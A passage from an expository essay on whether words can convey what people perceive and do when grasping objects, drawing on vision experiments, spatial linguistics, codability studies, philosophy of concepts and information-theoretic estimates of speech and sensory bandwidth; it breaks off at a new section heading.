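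Other illusions do seem to affect judgement but not grip. Smeets, Kleijn and colleagues (2020), in *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture*, put wooden bars 1.5 to 5 cm long on printed backgrounds that made them look longer or shorter. The backgrounds changed nineteen people's judgements of length by about 10 per cent but did not measurably change their grip. Smeets and colleagues believe that people grasp by using the positions of a bar's ends, and their illusion changes how long the bar looks without changing where its ends seem to be. The Ebbinghaus illusion also shifts where the edges seem to be, which would explain why it affects the hand. Smeets and colleagues therefore don't think their result requires an unconscious visual system. If they are right, people see the positions that guide their fingers, but the experimenter asked them about length.

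### Walking to a target and judging a hill

In similar experiments on distance by Jack Loomis, John Philbeck and others, people look at a target on the ground, put on a blindfold and try to walk to it. On average, they stop close to targets as far as about 20 metres away. When they state the distance in feet or metres instead, they typically give about 80 per cent of the true figure, so they say a target 10 metres away is eight metres away.

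Loomis and Philbeck concluded that people use the same perceived distance to walk to a target and to estimate its distance in words, rather than having better information when they walk. When most of the visual cues to distance were removed, people's walking and their verbal estimates went wrong in the same way. People could also set off at an angle to the target, turn when told to, and still finish near it, so they were not simply carrying out a number of steps planned in advance. On this account, the extra error in the verbal estimates would arise when people convert the perceived distance into metres.

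Judgements of slope are less accurate. Dennis Proffitt and colleagues reported in 1995 that people said a 5-degree hill was about 20 degrees and a 10-degree hill about 30. The same people were much more accurate when they matched the hill's slope by tilting a board with a hand they rested on it, without seeing the board. Proffitt took this as a sign that people have more accurate information for guiding their movements than for describing what they see.

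Frank Durgin and colleagues argued in 2010 that the board had been accurate by accident. When they tested it with sloping surfaces within arm's reach, people set it much too low, though they were fairly accurate when they held out a hand at the same slope. People are poor at sensing how far they have bent their wrist, and Durgin thought this error happened to cancel out their exaggerated impression of the hill. On his account, people use the same exaggerated impression to describe a slope and to act on it.

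### Absent from awareness, or hard to report?

DF's results, especially with the blocks, are still the best evidence that people can use information they are not aware of. Other patients add support. JS, who had damage to different parts of the ventral stream, showed a similar split between grasping objects and perceiving them. A young woman with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side opened her hand to suit objects she could not consciously see. These cases show that a human brain can guide a grasp without the person perceiving the object's shape, but not how often this happens in people who perceive shape normally.

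The division between the pathways may also be less sharp than Goodale and Milner first proposed. *Causal evidence for dorsal stream involvement in object shape recognition*, a recent study, cites new evidence that the dorsal stream may help compute some of the features people use to recognise objects. Goodale and Milner called the way the two streams work together "the big unanswered question".

Suppose, though, that they are right about healthy people, and someone correctly says that the handle of a mug is about two centimetres thick. The ventral stream supplied that answer, while the dorsal stream made its own estimate to guide the hand. The person can't report the dorsal estimate, but a listener doesn't need it, because the ventral one gives the same thickness. Premise 1 would be true in this case even though the listener had lost nothing.

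If Loomis and Durgin are right, the information is available to the speaker but hard to express accurately. The person who walks to the target but calls it eight metres away knows the distance well enough but misjudges how long a metre is. An estimate such as "about thirteen of my steps" might be more accurate, and practice with a tape measure would probably help.

So for the size, distance and slope of things in plain view, the evidence from healthy people gives premise 1 little support. The premise is better supported for the movement itself, such as the corrections people make when an object slips. But in most of these vision experiments, volunteers had to report only on the object. Kopiske's volunteers, for example, never had to say how wide they had opened their hands.

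## What words for space say and leave out

Someone who can see exactly where a mug stands on a table will probably still say only that it is "near the edge" or "to the left of the plate". Premise 2 is that spatial words like these are too coarse for what people perceive. It is easy to show that prepositions are coarse, but harder to tell whether other words do better, whether speakers of other languages have the same trouble, and whether adding words could fix it.

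### How a preposition works

In *The Fundamental System of Spatial Schemas in Language*, the linguist Leonard Talmy works out what a preposition means by changing a scene until the preposition no longer fits. He starts with "The board lay across the road". A baguette in the board's place lies "on" the road, so an object lying across another must be at least as long as the other is wide. A board pointing down the road lies "along" it, and a board lifted off the road is "above" it. Talmy finds nine such conditions for "across", including that the board touches both edges of the road and is roughly at right angles to it.

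The conditions for using "across" are therefore fairly strict, but many other changes don't affect whether the word applies. The board can lie flat or stand on its edge, and it could even be a cable. Size doesn't matter either, since an ant can crawl across a palm and a bus can drive across a country. Linguists call the pattern of conditions for using such a word its schema.

Talmy finds that prepositions and similar grammatical forms in many languages use the same small set of distinctions. They sort the angle between two lines into only two or three categories: roughly parallel, roughly perpendicular and perhaps something in between. They distinguish four or five distances, and they sort number into "one" ("near the boulder"), "two" ("between the boulders"), "several" ("among the boulders") and "many" ("amidst the cornstalks"). Talmy points out that people distinguish finer angles than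 these when they see and move.

Talmy (2023) gives rotation as another example in *Relations across Cognitive Faculties*. People watching someone twirl a baton can see it spin about an axis at any tilt. But English speakers have just two short words for the axis. They say a bucket turns "around" if the axis is vertical and "over" if the axis is horizontal.

Nouns convey more about shape than prepositions do. Landau and Jackendoff (1993), in *“What” and “where” in spatial language and spatial cognition*, argue that people name objects by their shape in some detail, including hollows, surfaces and parts. When people say where an object is, they ignore nearly all of its shape except its main axes, and they use prepositions that express coarse relations such as containment, contact and relative direction. A listener who hears "mug" can expect an open top and probably a handle, while "on" adds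 little more than contact and support.

Landau and Jackendoff suggest two reasons for this. Languages may tend to drop geometric detail, and the mind may also represent what things are in more detail than where they are. The second reason seems doubtful when someone is about to grasp something, because a hand that lands two centimetres from the handle will miss it. At least some of the brain's information about location must be much more precise than what a preposition conveys.

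### The mug to the left of the plate

Suppose a plate is in the middle of a table, and someone says, "The mug is to the left of the plate." That sentence is true whether the mug touches the plate's rim or is half a metre away, and whether it is slightly nearer to the speaker than the plate is or slightly farther. It is also true whether the mug is upright, upside down or on its side, and whether it is a child's mug or a beer mug.

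A rough count shows how much this leaves open. Assume that the mug is upright and that "to the left" covers an area of 30 by 40 cm beside the plate. To the nearest centimetre, the mug can then be in 1,200 places. If its handle can point in 36 directions, ten degrees apart, the number of arrangements is:

30 × 40 × 36 = 43,200

Someone reaching for the handle with their eyes shut would need to know, at least roughly, which of these was the real one. But a guest who has asked which mug is hers can look at the table, so the sentence is enough for her.

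### Whose left?

But if the guest is sitting opposite the speaker, she may pick up the wrong mug, because the speaker's left is her right. *The Thaayorre think of Time Like They Talk of Space* gives a similar example, in which someone hears that the glass on the left contains wine and the one on the right contains poison. The listener needs to know where the speaker is standing to tell which glass is safe.

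The linguist Stephen Levinson distinguishes three frames of reference, which are ways of fixing a direction:

- In the relative frame, the direction depends on a viewer. The mug is to the left of the plate as the speaker sees it.
- In the intrinsic frame, it depends on the parts of an object. A mug in front of a television is on the same side as the screen, wherever the speaker is.
- In the absolute frame, it depends on something fixed, such as the compass or the course of a river. *Spatialization of Time in Mian* gives the example "The school is upriver of the hospital."

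English speakers mostly use the first two. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, have no regular system of left and right based on the speaker's viewpoint. According to *Time and Space in Tzeltal*, they locate things of any size by the overall slope of their land, which falls towards the north. A machete, for example, can stand "downhillwards of the doorway". *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* reports that speakers of Arrernte and Guugu Yimithirr, in Australia, also use absolute directions where English speakers would use left and right.

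A Tzeltal speaker who describes a mug as downhill of a plate has to know which way is downhill, but a listener can find the mug from any seat. An English speaker who says the mug is to the left of the plate doesn't need to know that, but the listener has to know where the speaker was sitting. Neither speaker has said how far away the mug is or which way its handle points.

Researchers disagree about whether these habits of speech change how people think about space. Majid, Bowerman and colleagues argue in *Can language restructure cognition?* that they can. Li and Gleitman (2002) found in *Turning the tables* that the way people solved a spatial task depended on which landmarks they could see nearby, which suggests that people can switch frames without learning a new language. Premise 2 doesn't depend on who is right, because both sides can accept that people see more of a scene than they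 mention.

Languages also differ in how they divide up contact and containment, contrary to a standard view, described by Levinson (2003), that "in", "on" and "under" express simple notions shared by people everywhere. Talmy gives examples from Dutch and Korean. Dutch speakers use *op* for something that rests comfortably on a surface and *aan* for something that has to be held up against gravity, so flesh is *op* the bones of a living person and *aan* the bones of a dead one. Korean speakers use one verb for fitting things together snugly and another for fitting them loosely. They therefore routinely mention how tightly things fit, which matters when handling them, whereas English speakers can leave this out by saying "put it in".

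### Unsayable in one language, or in all?

*Differential Ineffability and the Senses* (Levinson and Majid, 2014) separates two degrees of ineffability. An experience is weakly ineffable if a particular language has no expression for it at a particular time, and strongly ineffable if no language has one. The paper's example of weak ineffability is blue in Yélî Dnye, a language of Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea. To describe something blue, a speaker has to compare it to the shallow sea over sand. The listener may then wonder how shallow the sea is, or whether the speaker means the colour or the texture.

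Some philosophers deny that anything is strongly ineffable. John Searle held that people can in principle say anything they can think, since they can always add words to their language. Levinson and Majid answer with Friedrich Nietzsche's observation that every leaf is different and that calling them all "leaves" ignores the differences. No finite vocabulary could capture everything about one particular leaf. They concede that this may not refute Searle, because vocabularies can grow, but it does show a practical limit on what any language can express at a given time.

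Faces may be a case of strong ineffability. People find it very hard to describe someone well enough for a stranger to recognise them at a station. Police officers and model agencies would presumably have invented a better vocabulary by now if it were easy to do.

Levinson and Majid consider two kinds of explanation. One concerns cognitive architecture, meaning how the parts of the mind connect. The system that recognises faces may pass on only whose face it is, so a speaker can name the person but has no access to the details. In that case, people should be as bad at drawing a face from memory as they are at describing it, however well they can draw. The other explanation is that the speaker has the details but language is poorly suited to expressing them. A face depends on the exact placement of many features, whereas a spatial term relates at most two or three things. A language is unlikely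 to have a single word for "a mouth that is wider than the distance between the two pupils".

The first explanation is close to premise 1 and the second to premise 2. The drawing test could also distinguish them in the case of a mug. If someone can draw the curve of the handle from memory but can't describe it, they have the information and lack the words. Nobody could draw the correction their fingers made when the mug began to slip, because they didn't notice it.

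### Measuring codability

Researchers measure codability by asking many people to name the same thing and checking how far they agree. A common measure is Simpson's diversity index, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species. If *N* is the total number of answers and *n* is the number of people who gave a particular answer, then:

codability = sum of n × (n − 1) for all the different answers ÷ (N × (N − 1))

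Codability is the chance that two people's answers, picked at random, will be the same. It is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if no two people do. Suppose ten people name the colour of a mug, and eight say "blue" and two say "turquoise". The codability of the colour is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) ÷ (10 × 9), or 0.64. When they describe the shape of the handle, three say "curved", two say "round", two say "like an ear" and the other three each say something different. The codability of the shape is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1) ÷ (10 × 9), or 0.11.

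Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018), in *Differential coding of perception in the world's languages*, used this index with 313 people who spoke or signed 20 languages. The participants named colours, shapes, sounds, textures, tastes and smells. The languages produced 13 different rankings, and none matched the order that many Western writers have assumed to be universal, with sights easiest to describe and smells hardest. English came closest. Malay speakers agreed most about shapes and least about smells, while speakers of Umpila, in Australia, did the reverse.

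Some of the differences correlated with how people live. Codability for shapes averaged 0.51 in communities that make patterned pottery and 0.2 in the others. People who live in houses with corners agreed more about angular shapes than people who live in round ones, though only one community in the sample had round houses. Smells had low codability in most of the languages. Majid and colleagues conclude that cognitive architecture does not determine how well people can talk about each sense.

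These results support premise 2 only in part, because codability measures how far people agree on a description, not how detailed it is. If all ten people had called the handle "curved", its codability would have been the maximum of 1, although "curved" fits almost every handle. A better test of the premise is what Levinson and Majid call communication accuracy, where one person describes an item and another tries to pick it out from a set. The study also left out the sensations that matter most in lifting a mug. Participants touched materials such as felt and sandpaper, but nobody asked them to describe a weight, the position of their fingers or how hard they were pressing.

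### The Jahai and smell

The Jahai, who hunt and gather in the rainforests of the Malay Peninsula, have about a dozen words for kinds of smell. One covers the musty smell of old dwellings, mushrooms and stale food. Another is for a bloody smell that attracts tigers, which comes from things such as squirrel blood and crushed head lice. These words name the smell itself, as "red" names a colour, whereas English speakers usually name a source, as in "it smells like a banana".

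Majid and Burenhult (2014), in *Odors are expressible in language*, asked ten Jahai men and ten American men to name 12 smells and 80 colours. All 12 smells were familiar to the Americans but not to the Jahai. The Jahai agreed about smells as much as they did about colours. The Americans agreed far less about smells, and their descriptions of smells were more than four times as long as those of colours. One American, trying to name cinnamon, said he couldn't get the word and eventually settled on a brand of chewing gum.

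*Olfactory language and abstraction across cultures* (Majid, Burenhult and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger study in which 30 Jahai and 30 Dutch people smelled 37 single chemicals. The Jahai took about two seconds to answer, and the Dutch took more than 13. The Jahai gave 22 different descriptions and the Dutch gave 707, including one about food in a pot at granny's. Both groups made similar faces when they first smelled the chemicals, so their initial reactions don't seem to explain the difference.

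So English speakers' trouble with smells is at least partly cultural. The same could be true of their trouble with handles. Some trades do have their own words for shapes. An architect or cabinetmaker, for example, can call a double curve an "ogee".

But the Jahai words are broad. A Jahai speaker who calls something musty has not told the listener whether it is a mushroom or an old house, and an English speaker who correctly says "cinnamon" has been more specific. The Jahai also agreed less about colours than the Americans did, which made it easier for their agreement about smells to match their agreement about colours. Their example shows that people can learn to name a neglected kind of experience quickly and consistently, but not that they can name every difference they notice.

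### More shades than concepts

Some philosophers think perception is too detailed for concepts, not just for the words of a particular language. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans doubted that people have as many concepts of colour as there are shades they can tell apart. Christopher Peacocke made a similar argument about shape. Someone looking at a mountain range may think of some peaks as rounded and others as jagged, but the outlines they see are much more specific.

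If experience were entirely conceptual, the argument goes, people would need a concept for each shade and outline they see. They don't seem to have nearly enough, so some of what they experience must be nonconceptual. Peacocke suggested describing this part of experience by how the space around the viewer is filled. For each direction and distance, the description would record whether there is a surface and, if so, its colour, texture and slant. The viewer doesn't need the concepts used in the description.

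John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that people do have enough concepts. Someone looking at a handle can think "that shape", and the handle supplies the detail. They can form a new concept this way for any shape they see, so they don't need a stock of ready-made ones. McDowell added that the person must be able to keep the shape in mind for at least a short time after it is out of sight, and recognise it again.

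Diana Raffman's work on perception and memory shows that condition is hard to meet. People can perceive much finer differences than they can remember. They can see a difference between two very similar reds side by side, but if they are shown just one of them a little later, they often can't tell which it is. Raffman found the same problem in music, where a listener may hear that one note is slightly sharper than another but remember only that both were an A. If a concept has to last beyond the moment, people lack concepts for many of the shades and pitches they can tell apart.

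A defender of McDowell could drop the condition and say that someone has the concept only while looking at the shade. That would save the view that experience is conceptual, but it would mean accepting concepts that a person can't use a minute later.

McDowell could be right about thought without weakening premise 2, which is about words. "That shape" helps only a listener who can see the handle. Raffman's point matters more for narration, because people usually describe an action after it is over. Her point also limits Searle's idea that speakers can always add words. Someone could invent a name for the exact curve of a handle, but if they couldn't recognise the curve the next day, they wouldn't know when to use the name.

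People can get around this by keeping a sample. According to Levinson and Majid, the Vatican has kept a set of 30,000 labelled colour chips since the 1500s to reproduce mosaics. A restorer can hold a chip against the wall instead of having to remember the colour.

### Numbers, drawings and gestures

Measurement is another way around the problem. The sentence "The centre of the mug is 22 cm to my left of the centre of the plate and 5 cm farther from me, and the handle points straight at me" is long-winded but ordinary English, and it picks out one of the 43,200 arrangements. Premise 2 is therefore true of prepositions and most everyday spatial words, but false of language as a whole, which includes numbers and units.

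The speaker has to know the numbers, and without a ruler they may get them wrong, like the people who saw a distant target well enough to walk to it but underestimated how many metres away it was. Describing a curved handle would also take many measurements, so a drawing would usually be quicker.

In *The Body Speaks a Different Language*, the psychologist Barbara Tversky points out that most words bear no resemblance to what they mean, whereas many gestures do. She describes a toddler who mistook a tube of lotion for toothpaste. When Tversky told her what it was, the child rubbed her own arm to show that she understood. Tversky also describes a woman, blind since birth, who gestured while giving someone directions. Her hands drew straight lines for the streets and bent for the turns, making a map of the route, though she couldn't know whether her listener was looking.

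A gesture can show size and shape by degrees, which prepositions can't. Someone describing a fish can move their hands slightly farther apart to show that it was slightly longer. They can also trace an ogee in the air without knowing the word. But gestures leave things out too. Tversky notes that the gesture for a big fish shows its length and horizontal orientation, but not its shape or how it swims. Gestures are also less precise than drawings, and they disappear at once.

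Signers can show shapes and movements in space, as people do when they gesture, but signers of the three sign languages that Majid and colleagues tested did not, as a group, agree more than speakers did. According to Levinson and Majid, signers can vary a sign by degrees but still tend to interpret it as belonging to a category, as speakers do with words.

A person describing how they picked up a mug can trace the curve of the handle with a finger, show its thickness with finger and thumb, and tilt their wrist to the angle of the grasp. These gestures convey much of what "I picked it up by the handle" leaves out. They convey force less well, because a hand closing on an imaginary mug looks much the same whether the mug is dry or wet, although a wet mug may have to be gripped twice as hard.

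## Language as a lossy channel

Numbers, drawings and gestures can supply much of what prepositions leave out, but they all take time. Premise 3 is that speech is too narrow a channel to make up for coarse words. Whether that is true depends on how much there is to convey, how fast people talk and how much error a listener can tolerate. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory in 1948, showed how to measure all three in the same unit.

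### Bits, capacity and distortion

A bit is the information that someone gains by learning which of two equally likely possibilities holds. With more possibilities, all equally likely, the formula is:

bits = log₂(number of possibilities)

The sentence "The mug is to the left of the plate" fits 43,200 arrangements, so it leaves out about 15.4 bits of information. A listener could identify the actual arrangement with 16 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, each of which roughly halves the number of possibilities.

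If some possibilities are likelier than others, the answer is worth less on average. Shannon called this average the entropy, written H. If *p* is the probability of each possibility, then:

H = sum of p × log₂(1 ÷ p) for all the possibilities

A reader who has read "the mug is on the tab" can probably guess the next two letters. Because English is this predictable, Shannon estimated that each letter carries only about one bit of information, compared with 4.7 bits if letters were chosen at random.

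The capacity of a channel is the most information per second that anyone can send through it reliably, using the best possible code:

capacity = greatest possible (uncertainty before receiving − uncertainty after receiving) per second

Suppose someone answers yes-or-no questions by nodding or shaking their head once a second. If the listener never misreads them, the channel's capacity is one bit per second. If the listener misreads a random 11 per cent of the answers, the capacity falls to half a bit per second. Shannon proved that a sender who stays below capacity can make errors as rare as they like by adding enough redundancy, and that this is impossible above capacity.

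Lossy compression shortens a message by discarding part of it, as when a phone saves a photograph as a JPEG. The loss is the uncertainty that remains about the original:

information lost = H(original) − information the short version gives about the original

The more error the receiver will accept, the fewer bits the sender needs. Engineers call this the trade-off between rate and distortion. For a single measurement, such as how far along a table a mug is, it works out roughly as:

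bits = log₂(range ÷ size of the smallest step)

Specifying a position along a one-metre table takes 6.6 bits to the nearest centimetre and 10 bits to the nearest millimetre, so ten times the precision requires only about 50% more bits. An exact position would take infinitely many bits, so every description of a position is lossy, including one from a laser scanner.

### How fast people talk

In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared the speed of speech in 17 languages. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, the languages carry from 5 to 8 bits per syllable. That is equivalent to choosing each syllable from between 32 and 256 equally likely ones. Multiplying bits per syllable by syllables per second gives nearly the same rate for every language, about 39 bits per second. At that rate, speakers of a 5-bit language say nearly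 eight syllables a second and speakers of an 8-bit language about five.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, think 39 bits per second is too high because it ignores much of the redundancy in language. They estimate that someone listening to a talk in English at 160 words a minute takes in about 13 bits per second.

Neither figure is the capacity of speech, because people don't use the best possible code. Both measure how hard it is to predict a speaker's words, not how much those words tell a listener about a mug.

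### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, who are neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, collected rates for many other activities. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, at about one bit each. Meister told The Transmitter that this amounts to about 1,000 different strings of letters the typist could produce in the next second. In another example, a champion looked at a scrambled Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds, then solved it blindfolded. Identifying one arrangement of the cube takes 65 bits, so he took in about 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's other figures are mostly similar:

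| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | 5 |
| Playing Tetris | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between small targets | 10–12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The senses take in far more. A cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in each eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and divide it by 10 to get a ratio of 100 million, which they say is still largely unexplained.

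The ratio of 100 million applies to nearly everything people do deliberately, so it supports premise 3 less than it seems to. If people see, type, move and talk at similar rates, speech isn't unusually slow. Zheng and Meister accuse Elon Musk of overlooking this. He has said that fingers are too slow for communicating with computers, and he founded Neuralink to connect brains directly to computers. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, so he could use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that the brain's limit is "roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation".

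Many people feel that they take in far more than this at a glance. Zheng and Meister regard the feeling as an illusion that arises because people can find detail wherever they choose to look. They mention a dinner-party test in which guests close their eyes and try to describe the scene in front of them.

But Zheng and Meister count a difference between two actions only if it matters to the task. Two keystrokes differ if they produce different letters, but not if one lasts 91 milliseconds and the other 92. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) uses a Rubik's cube to show what this leaves out. The solver may decide only a few times a second which face to turn, but each turn also involves placing the fingers, steadying the grip and correcting it by touch, none of which is counted. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious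 tasks "airtight" but pointed out that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025).

A speaker can therefore keep up with someone picking up a mug if we count only the choices that person makes. The hand is much faster if we also count every small correction, but by premise 1, the person can't report those corrections anyway.

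### The mug in numbers

For the position of a mug, which anyone can see or measure, it is possible to work out how long an ideal description would take. Suppose the mug is somewhere in a cube of space one metre across, and the listener needs to know where to within 2 mm. There are 500 steps in each direction, so the position takes:

log₂(500 × 500 × 500) = 26.9 bits

Three angles give the mug's orientation. In steps of 3 degrees, there are 120 steps in a full circle, so the orientation takes:

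log₂(120 × 120 × 120) = 20.7 bits

This slightly overstates the information needed to specify the orientation, because some combinations of angles give the same orientation. The total is about 48 bits. At 39 bits per second, a speaker could convey it in 1.2 seconds, using six to ten syllables. At Zheng and Meister's 13 bits per second, it would take just under four seconds.

But this requires a code in which every possible pose has its own string of syllables, and no one speaks such a code. The English sentence describing the mug as 22 cm to the left of the plate and 5 cm farther away, with its handle towards the speaker, supplied only the missing 15.4 bits. It has 30 words and takes about twelve seconds to say, whereas the ideal code would take 0.4 seconds. Most of the words specify what the numbers refer to. Two people who had agreed on the order in advance could just say "twenty-two, five,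 six o'clock".

Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, suggest why languages don't work like the ideal code. In their simulations, codes that limited predictive information, the information shared between earlier and later parts of a message, divided messages into words and phrases, each for a more or less independent feature. An English speaker can reuse "left" and "handle" in the next sentence, while someone using the ideal code would have to learn about 216 trillion separate names for poses of the mug.

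### Steering a hand by voice

It takes far more information to control a moving hand. Suppose a guide has to set twenty joint angles, choosing from 32 positions for each (5 bits), ten times a second:

20 × 5 × 10 = 1,000 bits per second

That is about 26 times as fast as speech. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates 465 bits per second for whole-body posture, using 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, also sampled ten times a second.

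Both calculations treat the joints as independent and each position as unrelated to the one before, so they overstate the information. Because finger joints tend to move together, a guide might need to describe only four main patterns instead of twenty angles, which would reduce the hand's rate to 200 bits per second. Fingers also move smoothly, so the listener could infer most positions from a few.

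A simple reach may need very little. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Fitts measured the difficulty of moving to a target as:

bits = log₂(2 × distance ÷ width of the target)

For a handle 2 cm wide and 40 cm away, this gives 5.3 bits, about as much information as one syllable. The hand can follow many slightly different paths and still land on the handle, so nobody has to specify the path exactly. This is the rate-distortion trade-off again, with the handle's width setting the permitted error.

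Spoken guidance would be too slow to correct someone's grip on a slipping mug, however much information speech could carry. The instruction itself is short, and "squeeze harder" might convey only a bit or two about what to do. But Johansson and Westling's volunteers changed their grip or their lift 60 to 80 milliseconds after a slip began, and a single syllable lasts 130 to 200 milliseconds. The guide would also need time to notice the slip, and the listener would need time to react to the words.

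Premise 3 therefore holds for controlling a hand from moment to moment, partly because of the amount of information involved and partly because of the delay, but not for describing where a mug is, at least if the speaker has measurements and a few seconds.

### A child's eyes and a model's text

In *AI and the limits of language*, Browning and LeCun base an argument about understanding, not just control, on the low bandwidth of language. They write that every way of representing the world compresses it, but each keeps different things. Language can express objects, their properties and the relations between them at a high level of abstraction, but it is bad at conveying irregular shapes, brushwork and the movements of surfing. Pictures have their own limits, since nobody can draw "Either Picasso or Twombly". A machine trained on text therefore acquires "a small part of human knowledge through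 a tiny bottleneck". Some of what they wrote about the models of 2022 is out of date, such as the claim that they could keep track of only about a paragraph, but the point about bandwidth doesn't depend on it.

LeCun has since put numbers on the comparison. In the version he has used in recent talks, a large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or 100 trillion bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, while the two optic nerves carried about two million bytes a second:

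16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million = 115 trillion bytes

By this estimate, the child has already received as much data through the eyes as the model gets from all that text. In 2024 LeCun assumed that the optic nerves carried ten times as much, and estimated that the child had received about fifty times as much data as the largest models of the time.

Both of his figures for the optic nerves are plausible. Zheng and Meister estimate that one optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits per second, or 12.5 million bytes. But this is a raw rate, and much of the signal is redundant. Although the retina compresses the signal at least tenfold before it enters the nerve, most of a scene still looks the same from one moment to the next.

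Suppose instead that the child takes in 10 bits per second, as Zheng and Meister believe. Four years of waking life then come to only 72 million bytes. At one bit per character, the model's text also shrinks, to about 12 trillion bytes, but it is now about 170,000 times larger than what the child took in. The two ways of counting give such different results that the comparison can't establish that text is the narrower source.

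LeCun answers that redundancy is useful for learning. In the interview *Learning Abstractions*, he recalls advocating for many years for self-supervised learning, in which a system predicts missing parts of its input from the rest. It can do this only if the parts are related. Nobody could learn to predict random noise, however many bits it contained. A child may likewise learn a lot from watching cups tip and roll that never shows up in a memory test.

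Zheng and Meister doubt that unconscious learning adds much. They cite experiments in which the visual cortex of kittens raised among vertical stripes partly reorganised. The kittens saw lines only within about 40 degrees of tilt instead of the usual 180, and learning that difference takes log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits. But the tilt of stripes is much simpler to learn than how cups behave, so the example doesn't settle how much a child learns from watching.

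Children born blind are a problem for LeCun's calculation because they receive none of these trillions of bytes of visual data, yet they learn to talk and to pick up cups. Their case shows that a large quantity of visual data isn't necessary, but not that text would be enough, since they still have touch and movement. LeCun has not softened his view of language models. He told an audience in April that "they fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

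### Ineffability as lost information

LeCun's comparison concerns how much reaches a learner. Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, try to explain how much of an experience is left by the time someone reports it. They define the richness of an experience as its entropy, and its ineffability as the information lost on the way to the message:

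ineffability = H(experience) − information the message gives about the experience

According to Ji and colleagues, a person who describes what they see loses information in stages. The sensory areas of the brain process the image and pass the results to working memory, which holds the few things a person has in mind. Activity there passes through short-lived states before settling into one of a limited number of stable patterns, called attractors. Different starting points can lead to the same attractor, just as a ball dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, so the final pattern doesn't show where the activity began. Only the stable pattern lasts long enough to reach the parts of the brain that produce speech. The person loses more information when putting it into words. Their example is someone who says they "saw a fat cat", which leaves out the cat's colour, pose and surroundings.

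The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that no later stage can restore information lost at an earlier one. The message can't contain more information about the experience than the stable pattern does. If the short-lived states are part of the experience, even a speaker with a perfect vocabulary would have to leave something out. Ji and colleagues take no position on whether those states are conscious.

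Ji and colleagues apply the model to George Sperling's 1960 experiment, in which people briefly shown a grid of letters said they had seen more letters than they could name. If Sperling told them just after the grid disappeared which row to report, they could name the letters in that row, whichever it was, but not those in the other rows as well. Ji and colleagues suggest that all the letters were still available in sensory areas for a moment, while working memory held one row and a rough estimate of what was missing. Similarly, people might know that a description is incomplete without being able to supply the rest.

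For communication between two people, Alice and Bob, Ji and colleagues switch from entropy to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. With entropy, if Bob thought of Beethoven whenever Alice talked about tennis, his thoughts would perfectly predict hers without resembling them at all. Using Kolmogorov complexity, they prove a limit on how much more information Bob needs to reconstruct Alice's experience from her words than someone who also had full knowledge of her brain. The extra is at most about the length of a program that would turn a description of how his brain works into a description of hers.

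This fits the common belief that people find it easier to share experiences with others like them. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on the extra loss. The loss must be small if Alice and Bob are very similar, but it could be large or small if Bob has been blind from birth and Alice is describing red.

The model also gives no figure for how much people lose. Ji and colleagues point out that a message of *n* characters needs at most 8*n* bits, whereas the brain has up to 100 billion neurons, but they don't estimate how much of the brain's activity belongs to the experience of seeing a mug. They conclude that any experience can in principle be described, if the description can be long enough. That would make ineffability a matter of degree, though the full description might be a list of brain activity that no human could read.

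This model mostly does not cover the grip corrections from the lifting experiments, because Ji and colleagues measure what is lost from conscious experience, and the volunteers rarely noticed that the object had slipped.

### What the listener already knows

If Bob is similar to Alice, he can use his own experience to fill in what her words omit. Engineers call what the receiver already has side information, and it reduces what the sender has to supply:

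bits needed = H(what the sender wants to convey, given what the receiver already knows)

Picking out one mug from eight on a shelf takes 3 bits. A guest who already knows that hers is one of the two blue ones needs only 1 more bit, which "the big one" provides. In 1973 David Slepian and Jack Wolf proved that a sender can save these bits without knowing exactly what the receiver knows, as long as the sender knows how closely that knowledge is related to the message.

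Jiang uses this to explain how conversation can be rich at such a low rate. Two people who share a language, a history and a view of the same table need only a few words to refer to something they share or to update it. Browning and LeCun make a similar point with "the box was in the pen". "Pen" could mean a writing tool or a playpen, but anyone who knows the usual sizes of boxes and pens can work out which.

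"Pick it up by the handle" may be enough instruction for someone with working hands, because they have picked up thousands of things before. Similarly, Zheng and Meister propose that paralysed people who can speak could direct a robotic exoskeleton with a few words, such as "Siri: sip beer", instead of having surgery to implant electrodes. This works only if the machine can already bring a glass to someone's mouth without spilling it, because the command names a movement without describing how to make it.

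Side information therefore weakens premise 3 but somewhat supports premise 4, that the missing part is what doing requires. Browning and LeCun draw the second conclusion, arguing that people need so few words because they share a deep nonlinguistic understanding, and that language would be of little use without it.

But side information can also come from earlier words. A guest may know which mug is hers because someone told her last week. At 39 bits per second, an hour of talk carries about 140,000 bits, so even a slow channel can deliver a great deal over several years. The low rate of speech therefore doesn't show that what a listener already knows must come from handling things.

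### A movement written as text

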